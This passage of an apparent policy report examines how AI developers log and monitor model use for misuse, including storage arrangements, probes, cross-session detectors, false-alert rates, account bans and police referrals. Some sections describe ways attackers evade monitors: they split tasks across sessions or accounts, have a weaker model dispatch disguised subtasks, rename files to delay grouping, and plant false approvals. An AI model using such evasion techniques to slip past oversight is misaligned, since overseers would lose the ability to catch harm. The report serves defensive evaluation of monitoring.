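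Automated systems then look for patterns across the related exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the bank receives the full alert and can read the conversations in its own systems. OpenAI uses this limited information to decide whether to act against the account. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose to share the conversations as evidence.

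Selective storage reduces the amount of sensitive material in the log, but it can miss an attack spread across many requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker sends 50 requests that all look harmless, so no classifier refers them, and that the system stores a random 2% of exchanges. On average it stores one of the 50. Connecting the requests takes at least two of them, and the chance of storing two or more is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 26%. The system would do better if it sampled more heavily from accounts that already looked unusual.

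EFS apparently stores all the bank's traffic. Anthropic or its cloud partner transfers the prompts and responses to storage that the bank controls, under the bank's own keys, and keeps no copy. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec reports that the bank can fetch it from its own storage or feed it into the software that already collects its security alerts. The bank's security team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

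On Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the EFS checks, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Customers can adopt parts of EFS separately, for instance by choosing fully automated review without moving the log to their own storage.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and responses, apparently all of them |
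| Who stores it | Customer; OpenAI is developing an option to store it under customers' keys | Customer, if it chooses this option |
| How long | 30 days | Accounts differ |
| Who runs the detection | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's systems, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google |
| Who sees the alert | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer |
| Who reviews the conversations | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares them | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
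| Who pays | Customer supplies the storage | Anthropic charges nothing; customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer |
| Remaining exceptions | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review | Temporary ZDR without EFS for eligible customers |
| Status | Phased rollout since 22 September | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November; Microsoft Foundry to follow |

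The retention period under EFS is uncertain. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that the 30-day requirement remains and only the storage location changes, but The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is. If a customer could delete its log after two days, EFS would offer little more than the single-request checks Anthropic already ran under ZDR. A developer that lets customers hold the log should therefore set a minimum period, as OpenAI does, and check automatically that the records are still there.

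Before Anthropic announced EFS, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic handed both the case and the alert to the customer.

This helps the bank, because its security team can quickly find out whether an employee sent the requests or a thief used the employee's key. Its staff also have permission to read confidential material that outsiders may not see. But if the customer itself is malicious, the alert goes to the suspect. The managers of a front company could read the Safety Case, report that the alert was a false alarm and change their methods. Anthropic would still have its classifiers' labels, but these are weakest against the spread-out attacks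 that EFS is meant to catch.

OpenAI's arrangement is safer in this respect, because OpenAI learns that something serious has happened whatever the customer reports. But it has to judge the account on very little information. A criminal attack and an authorised test of the bank's own servers could both produce a severe alert in the same category. The developer could reduce mistakes by asking the customer for an explanation before closing an account, and by suspending access at once only when the alert is severe and the customer doesn't answer.

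Storing the log costs little. If the bank sent a million 40-kilobyte exchanges a day, 30 days of logs would fill 1.2 terabytes, which costs tens of dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Reading and moving the data costs extra, but paying people to review the alerts will usually cost much more. Help Net Security observes that under EFS the customer becomes responsible for staffing the alert queue.

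At the two-person security firm, the alerts would go to the people who sent the requests. The ordinary 30-day rule suits the firm better, because someone other than the two partners can then investigate. The firm may not be able to choose the other arrangement anyway, because Anthropic checks eligibility and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request form does not guarantee access.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September. Convective, writing on 30 September, relied on the implementation guide and mentioned no white paper. OpenAI now tells customers in its documentation that PSP requires storage they control and further technical and operational preparations. Its engineers have yet to solve some design problems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, names appeals, security incidents and software updates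 among the difficulties. With an update, for example, a customer that has approved one version of the scanning software has to trust the next one too.

### Logs that the law requires

Some customers must keep logs even if the developer doesn't require it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for systems with high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the system's "provider", roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Banks keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires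 of them.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Deployers should check which date applies to their system. Preparing early makes sense either way, because a company can't reconstruct events it never recorded.

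Legislators wanted these logs to show when a system creates a risk and to help the provider and the deployer monitor how it works in practice. Authorities can demand to see them. A deployer that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Customers don't have to give the logs to the developer of the underlying model before buying access. The logging duty depends on how a system is used, regardless of the model's capability, so it covers a simple program that ranks job applicants but generally not a frontier model that searches the bank's software for flaws.

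The bank may therefore need two kinds of record. If it builds a credit-scoring system on Claude, a 30-day log is too short for the Act. But an event log that satisfies the Act may lack the full prompts and responses that EFS has to search. The bank could meet both requirements by keeping the required events for six months but the full text for only 30 days. It would then avoid storing six months of model conversations that contain customers' financial details.

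## Detecting misuse in the logs and acting on it

Nobody at the bank can read a million exchanges a day, and no developer has enough staff to read all its customers' traffic. Software has to pick out the few conversations a person will look at. Typically, a classifier that uses little compute checks every request, and a stronger model examines whatever the classifier flags. Other software looks for patterns across an account's history. A person then decides whether the activity is misuse and what to do about it.

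### From a request to an alert

The classifier must use little compute because it runs on all traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a second language model check each step of an AI agent's work is often too slow and expensive. The paper instead uses a probe, a small classifier that adds little work because its input is numbers the model already computes internally while processing text. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe cut the model's output by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor. It also caught more of the harmful test material than a language model that read the text.

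Only a company that runs the model can use a probe. A bank that uses a model through an API sees the text but not the model's internal numbers, so its own checks have to rely on the text.

Developers can also use a probe to select requests for closer review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds, in which a more expensive language model examines only the requests whose scores fall between them. The developer can raise or lower the cost by moving the thresholds.

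According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI monitors ChatGPT with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises copies of known files. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the user meant.

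An alert also has to come at the right moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a "harm window" that opens when an AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In their main example, the window is open by message 25, and the agent sends out stolen data at message 68. An alert at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, while an alert at message 71 would come after the data had been sent. All 17 monitoring set-ups they tested timed their alerts poorly when a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

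### Patterns across sessions and accounts

Split tasks are even harder to detect when the parts are in different sessions. A check on one session can find only the harm visible there, and each part may have an innocent use. The person keeps the output from every session, even though the model starts each one with no memory of the others.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how splitting a harmful task across sessions affects the success rate, using nine models and two tasks. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when a single prompt contained the whole task and 37.4% of the time when the parts were in separate sessions. Some models, including GPT‑5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

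Their detection system, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that known kinds of attack require. After each session, software records which of these the model produced and adds them to the user's inventory. Components are never removed, so months of innocent use cannot dilute the evidence. When the inventory contains a set share of the components for one kind of attack, the system raises an alert.

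Magnet tracks what the model produced because users can lie about their reasons. But the two-person security firm might test its clients' staff with imitation phishing emails, and its inventory would then look the same as a criminal's. A reviewer can tell them apart only with information from outside the log, such as the purpose the firm declared when it applied and its clients' written authorisation.

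Isak and Dressman link sessions through a single user ID, so Magnet in this form misses someone who uses several accounts. To catch such a person, developers need other clues, like the shared payment methods and synchronized traffic that Anthropic found among the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a deployer attaches no codes for its end users, thousands of strangers look like one customer, and a system like Magnet could combine their harmless components into an attack that nobody planned.

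Clio, Anthropic's earlier system for finding patterns, dates from 2024. A model summarised each conversation without personal details, software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. Analysts could see what people used Claude for without reading individual chats, and Clio left out groups with too few users. Wybitul recommends systems like Clio for auditing logs because they reduce the risk of surveillance. The method suits misuse that many accounts have in common, such as a spam campaign, but it is a poor way to find a lone attacker, whose conversations would form a group below the minimum number of users.

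Newer systems, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, monitor individual customers again. They protect privacy by restricting who can read the conversations behind an alert.

OpenAI uses safety summaries in ChatGPT to carry safety-related context from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI reports that these summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A mistake in a summary can still affect how the model treats the user in later conversations.

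### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose customers run 10 million sessions in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones would raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

A stronger model now examines these alerts. It keeps 90% of the true ones and removes 99% of the false ones.

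| All figures invented | Classifier alone | With the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 86 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 46% |
| Harmful sessions missed | 5 | 14 |
| Staff time at 15 minutes per alert | 2,500 hours | 46 hours |

With the classifier alone, the developer would need about 17 full-time reviewers, who would find one real case in every 106 alerts. They would probably start to dismiss alerts out of habit. The stronger model reduces the work to about a third of one full-time job, but nine more harmful sessions go undetected.

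*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a general formula for such a system. A detector's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags harmful sessions divided by the rate at which it flags legitimate ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for the classifier and 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the stronger model. The odds that a session is harmful start at about 1 to 100,000, and each flag multiplies these odds by the detector's ratio. If both flag a session, the odds become 950 × 90/100,000 = 0.855, a probability of 0.855/1.855, or 46%.

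This calculation assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. If they come from the same family of models, they tend to fail on the same inputs. *Agentic Security* describes two differently worded prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". Suppose the stronger model always repeats the classifier's mistake on only a tenth of the false alerts. About 1,090 false alerts then remain instead of 100, and the share of correct alerts falls from 46% to 7%. A developer should therefore use two very different detectors, such as a probe and a language model that reads the text.

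Real detectors may also flag far more than 0.1% of legitimate use. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of the harmless records they used for calibration. If it flagged 5% of the 10 million sessions, it would raise 500,000 false alerts. A developer could still use it to select requests for a stronger model to review, but not to decide whom to suspend.

Careful vetting of customers makes this problem worse. If identity checks keep out nine in ten attackers, only 10 of the 10 million sessions are harmful. The same two detectors then produce about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only 8% of alerts are correct. An alert about a vetted customer is more likely to be false than the same alert about an unvetted one, which is another reason to ask the customer for an explanation before suspending the account.

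For small deployers, the difficulty is that alerts can be too rare to learn from. A company with 10,000 sessions a month and the same share of misuse would get about ten false alerts a month from the classifier and a true one roughly every ten months. With the stronger model, it would get only about two alerts a year, true or false. Reviewing them would take almost no work, but staff would get hardly any practice, and the company couldn't tell from so few alerts whether its system worked.

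The two-person security firm is worse off because its ordinary work looks like an attack. If the classifier flagged 5% of the firm's 10,000 monthly sessions, the partners would have 500 alerts a month, and the 125 hours of review would take up most of one partner's working time. Small deployers would do better to share reviewers, employed by the developer or an outside security company, who see enough cases to learn what real misuse looks like.

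### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

In the example, 54% of the alerts are still false after both detectors, so a developer that suspended an account at every alert would suspend more honest customers than attackers.

Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before any suspension. They compare this with banking, where a flagged transaction can go ahead if a reviewer finds it has a legitimate purpose. But an AI agent breaking into a server may finish before anyone opens the alert. Software could pause such an agent at once and leave the rest of the account working, and a person could then decide whether to impose a longer suspension.

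Milder measures are better when the evidence is uncertain. Wybitul suggests tightening restrictions gradually for repeat violations. OpenAI does something similar. People who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations can lead to permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). A warning does little harm to an honest user, but a malicious user learns from it to be more careful.

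Developers can also move a customer to a lower tier. If OpenAI took away the bank's access to Daybreak Red, the security team would lose its specialist model, but thousands of other employees could keep using the ordinary one. This is a sensible response when the doubts concern only the bank's security work.

Deployers need ways to act against individual end users. In its guidance on safeguards, Anthropic advises them to store an identifier with each API call and to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

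In April 2026 Anthropic suspended all of one company's accounts, more than 60 in total, according to Tom's Hardware. The company complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation for the suspension was a false positive. A business that depends on a model needs a human contact and a deadline for a decision on its appeal, because even a few days without access can cost more than the subscription.

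Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. Neither percentage measures how many bans were wrong, because spammers may not bother to appeal and some honest users may give up. Anthropic also judges the appeals against its own decisions.

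Appeals are harder when the customer holds the logs. Under Private Safety Processing, the bank may have to show confidential conversations to OpenAI to prove that an alert was false. Instead, an outside reviewer whom both sides trust could read them and report only the conclusion.

### Telling other developers

A banned customer can move to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues think this makes developers reluctant to ban anyone, because they lose a customer and may not prevent any misuse. They propose a shared list of banned users, which would remove that excuse but also spread mistakes. The company with 60 accounts could have lost access to every major model at once because of one false positive. Each entry should therefore include the reason for the ban and the evidence, expire after a fixed period, and come off every list if an appeal succeeds.

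Developers already have organisations through which they could share such information. OpenAI (2025) names the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and the Tech Coalition, which fights child sexual abuse online, among its industry partners. Developers can cooperate more easily against child sexual abuse than against hacking because abuse images are illegal whoever has them, and software can recognise known images. Working exploit code may belong to an honest tester, so another developer would need to know the circumstances before acting.

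### Telling the police

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. For threats of violence, OpenAI relies on its own policy and its reviewers' judgement. The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to a dispute over that judgement.

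In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened a second one. In February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the attack.

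OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered notifying the police about the account and decided against it (CP24, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April. The Government of British Columbia (2026) called the decision a "documented failure to notify law enforcement". The province sued OpenAI in September, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

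The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made the decision. Lawyers for victims and witnesses allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the original decision. He also denied that public relations or politics influenced it.

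Even by OpenAI's own description, the company detected the danger eight months before the attack but failed to respond effectively. It closed the user's account, which did not keep the user out, and alerted nobody who could have visited the home. But that decision looks easier now than it did in 2025. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other users with similar flags that year never hurt anyone.

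Under its current policy, set out in April 2026, OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

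One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of planning to kill his son and attack officers. OpenAI sent the information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil. Authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, OpenAI left out context that its own reviewers consider essential. A referral should include enough of the conversation for the police to judge whether the threat is serious.

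Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticised letting AI companies regulate themselves with no duty to report violent threats. Such a duty would make it harder for a company to keep quiet to protect its reputation. But if the law also punished missed threats, companies would probably report every doubtful case, and most of the people the police then visited would be harmless. A better law would set a threshold for reporting and require companies to record why they did not report a case when their own investigators had recommended doing so.

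OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It could make the report useful by publishing how many cases its investigators recommended for referral, how many it referred and how many the police found to be baseless.

### When the alert goes to the customer

The reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case worked for OpenAI and could read the conversations. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's staff review the alerts. If a bank employee is looking for flaws to sell, the bank will want to know, because it is likely to be a victim. Its security team can compare the log with the employee's duties and act the same day.

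The bank has less reason to be open if the employee attacked another company. A full investigation might lead to a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of access to the model, so even honest managers may be tempted to accept a weak explanation and close the case as a false alarm. If the managers ordered the attack, they have no reason to report it.

Anthropic says many customers, especially in regulated industries, asked for their own staff to do the review because those staff are already cleared to read confidential material. It also notes that companies have long monitored their employees for insider threats.

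These are good reasons to let the customer read the conversations first. But the customer may not report misuse when doing so would harm its own interests. If the customer stores the log and dismisses a true alert, Anthropic has no copy of the conversations that would expose this.

OpenAI sees the category and severity of each alert, so it can at least notice when a bank has had five severe alerts and explained none of them. But this information would rarely show that someone is in imminent danger, so a warning to the police would still depend on the customer.

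Developers could reduce the conflict without reading customers' logs. The detection software could send each serious alert to two people at the customer, one of them outside the department where it arose, and notify the developer if neither responds by a deadline. An outside auditor with the necessary clearance could reopen a random sample of cases the customer had closed as false alarms. A bank could ask its existing auditors to do this. The two-person firm has no second department, so it would need an outside reviewer for every serious alert.

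## Whether monitoring reduces misuse

Suppose an alert leads the bank's security team to an employee who has used the model to find flaws in the bank's software and plans to sell them. The team closes the employee's account. It has caught real misuse, but the employee may already have sold a flaw, or may continue at home with an open-weight model. People who say that monitoring works could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

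- Monitoring detects misuse. Researchers can test this on sessions that they already know to be harmful or harmless.
- Monitoring interrupts misuse. For this they also need to know when the harm happened and whether the alert came first.
- Monitoring deters misuse. They would have to compare how often people attempt misuse with monitoring and without it.
- Monitoring lowers total harm. They would have to count attacks in a way that doesn't depend on the developer's records, because an attacker who switches to another tool no longer appears there.

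Most of the evidence concerns detection. It comes from developers' reports on misuse and from experiments.

### How many accounts developers ban

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and a later update (Anthropic, 2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

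Bans rose almost eightfold in the last of these periods, but misuse may not have grown at the same rate. Anthropic may have gained users or improved its detection, and banning a single reseller with 20,000 fake accounts can add 20,000 to the count. In 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By July 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so the count may now include harmless users in unsupported countries.

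For its research on serious misuse, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excluded other accounts banned for such activity if they lacked enough detail to show the attackers' techniques, so the sample probably underrepresents attackers who left little evidence.

### What the misuse reports describe

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty targets around the world. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attackers' software split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive work, such as mapping a system or checking whether a password was valid. Anthropic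 identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. It noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days establishing its extent. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

The campaign is good evidence that linking sessions can expose an attack whose individual parts look harmless. But it shows that a developer can detect an operation without preventing all of its harm.

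Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the most serious hacking cases, the attackers had already obtained a great deal:

| Attacker | Targets | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority; email from at least eight organisations |
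| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Companies in several industries, and their customers | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations | Students' and citizens' personal data; in one month, more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment |
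| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, with access to at least 14 | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Anthropic can see what attackers did with Claude but has less evidence of what they would have achieved without it. The company judges that AI let individuals run campaigns that would recently have needed skilled teams. That is plausible, since one person built the activist's entire search engine for stolen personal data. But most of the techniques, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched devices, were old, so some of these attacks would probably have happened anyway.

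Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, the models covered by Anthropic's storage rule. This does not establish that attackers avoid models with stored logs, because most accounts on the older models also had 30-day storage by default. Anthropic attributes the lack of misuse to other safeguards, which make Fable and Mythos much less useful for hacking. Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers.

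OpenAI publishes similar case studies. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presents ten cases, four of them probably of Chinese origin, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is mostly about scams and covert influence operations. Brown and colleagues report that Google's threat intelligence group also described attackers who distributed their misuse. For the 2026 cases, Microsoft mainly corroborates part of Anthropic's account. In July it described how attackers had stolen data and spread malware through hotel WiFi, the method that Anthropic attributes to the Russian group.

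### How developers found the cases, and how late

Anthropic explains detection most clearly for nine influence operations, in which people used Claude to produce political propaganda under false identities. Its own systems and investigators found seven, and outside tips led to the other two. The research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operator writing for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI reported that a Kenyan operator had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found the same kind of activity on Claude.

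Developers have a better chance of interrupting propaganda than hacking, because a propagandist first has to build an audience. In one case, a French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little attention. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, but the articles may have attracted little attention because they were unconvincing. Anthropic also caught a commercial surveillance platform during its pilot, and had found no sign that the vendor had used the later stages against real people.

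Other bans came too late. A former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic stopped the operations covered in its report in December or later, so this ban came at least two months after the vote.

Monitoring has even less time to stop hacking. One group linked to ShinyHunters went from a stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites about two hours as the time content classifiers take to ban an account. Even at that speed, a ban would have come only about an hour before the group gained full control.

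Attackers can hide for much longer behind a stolen API key. One attacker used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and built software that switched between them. These periods only roughly indicate how long detection took, because a key also stops working when its owner replaces it. They are still worrying for the bank, because an attacker with its key would gain its good reputation as well as its access.

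### Why caught cases can't show how much misuse escapes

All these reports describe only misuse that somebody caught. If Anthropic found 50 operations in a year, there might have been 55 or 5,000. Anthropic also says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The average length or damage of these operations would therefore be weak evidence about misuse in general. For the same reason, the reports cannot support Anthropic's (2025) claim that its measures against misuse are "generally effective".

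A developer can use outside tips to estimate how many operations it misses. Suppose outsiders report 20 operations in a year, and the developer had already found 15 of them. If the outsiders' cases are typical, the developer finds about 75% of all operations. This estimate is too high if both sides notice the same clumsy operations and miss the same careful ones. But the estimate is still much more informative than a count of bans, and a developer could calculate it from records it already has.

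The two tips in Anthropic's report are not enough for this calculation. Anthropic would also have to say how many other tips concerned accounts it had already found.

### Experiments with known misuse

In an experiment, researchers know how much misuse there is because they plant it themselves. Two experiments compare monitors that judge one session at a time with monitors that judge several sessions together.

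Isak and Dressman tested their Magnet system on 336 scenarios that mixed successful attacks with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. A detector that examined each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. A second detector, which gave a language model the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%.

Magnet's better detection came with more false alarms. About 95% of its alerts were correct, compared with 96.2% for the detector that looked at single sessions. If half the scenarios were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones, and the single-session detector about 1.8%.

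Brown and colleagues studied attackers who use many accounts, whom Magnet would miss. They built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt‑oss‑120b, plans a hacking task and gives disguised pieces of it to separate copies of GPT‑5.2. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult hacking puzzles by itself, but solved 37% to 40% of them with this arrangement. An ordinary monitor could need more than twice as many steps to detect this attack as to detect other kinds.

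The researchers' own monitor groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. If a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether the pieces belong to one attack. The researchers hid 50 attack tasks in a stream of harmless conversations and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations.

| Test | Monitor that sees one session | Monitor that combines sessions |
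|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | Caught 44.6%; wrongly flagged about 1.8% | Caught 75.0%; wrongly flagged about 3.6% |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Caught 75.0%; wrongly refused 2.7% | Caught 81–87%; wrongly refused 2.4–3.1% |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Caught 55%; wrongly refused 1.5% | Caught 65.8%; wrongly refused 1.5% |

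Brown and colleagues report that combining sessions helped in every test, but that the advantage shrinks as harmful traffic becomes rarer. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor had to refuse 4.3% of the harmless conversations to catch 85% of the attacks, while the ordinary monitor had to refuse 9%.

Real misuse may be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. If a developer with 10 million sessions a month refused 4.3% of the harmless ones, it would refuse about 430,000 harmless sessions each month. This monitor, too, is therefore better suited to selecting cases for review than to blocking people.

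Linking accounts can also flag legitimate customers. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* tests a way to find API keys that one program supplies with requests from a shared queue, as a reseller's software might when it copies a model. The method flagged none of the independent human users in 2,000 trials, so its error rate for them is probably below 0.15%. But when an honest company spreads its work over several keys, as a bank with many internal teams might, the method cannot distinguish it from a copying campaign. If nine such companies and one campaign use a service, only one alert in ten is correct.

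### Error rates on ordinary use

The most realistic data come from Alfano and colleagues, who work for the model developer Reflection AI. They tested their probe on 6,282 records of AI agents at work, slightly more than half of them from actual use of models. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless records. A language model that read the text caught 72.7% of the harmful passages. The researchers used another AI system to identify the harmful passages, so the probe could also have learned that system's mistakes.

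The probe's false-positive rate depends greatly on what the customer does. It flagged 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but 5.7% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts sessions and the other single questions. Still, they suggest that a monitor that rarely affects ordinary programmers could disrupt the two-person security firm's work every day. Developers who publish a false-positive rate should therefore give separate rates for security professionals.

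Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had bypassed the model's own safeguards. Before they added the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With the probe, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged, and most flags came before the model began its answer. This is some of the best evidence that monitoring can interrupt misuse. But the attacking software had no information about the probe. Some attacks still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and a persistent attacker would look for those.

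Brown and colleagues let six testers who knew exactly how their monitor worked attack it for two months. The testers produced more than 100,000 attacks. They found that renaming files or changing their vocabulary delayed detection, because the monitor then put related requests into different groups. The researchers improved the monitor in response. It caught 82% of the sessions in which testers planted false approvals to mislead it. Unexpectedly, it also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them under different accounts.

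These rates may not last. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Detection in time

A monitor can recognise an attack reliably but time its alerts too poorly to stop it. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts and found that they timed their alerts poorly on split tasks. Yet given one harmful and one harmless transcript of such a task, the better monitors would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. A test that counts an alert anywhere in the transcript as a success would have missed the timing problem.

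The time available for review also varies. In the split tasks, a median of ten messages passed between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. When someone hid a malicious instruction in an email or web page that the agent read, only two messages passed, too few for any human review.

Monitoring across accounts can help. In the more diluted test by Brown and colleagues, the ordinary monitor allowed about 37 harmful steps in its slowest cases, while their cross-account monitor allowed about 25 and added almost no delay for roughly 99% of requests. But 25 steps may be enough to steal a database. The researchers also count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of the attacker's requests, so the attacker may have completed the others.

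### Deterrence and switching

A developer's logs do not show who decided against misuse for fear of getting caught, but developers' reports include many people who were not deterred. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after OpenAI disrupted it. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Officials of Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and hid their location to use Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in Iran.

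These cases include only people who tried to misuse a model, so they can't rule out that monitoring deters others. They do show that bans often fail to end an operation. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The Kenyan operator used both ChatGPT and Claude, which shows that a ban by one developer doesn't necessarily stop someone from using another's models.

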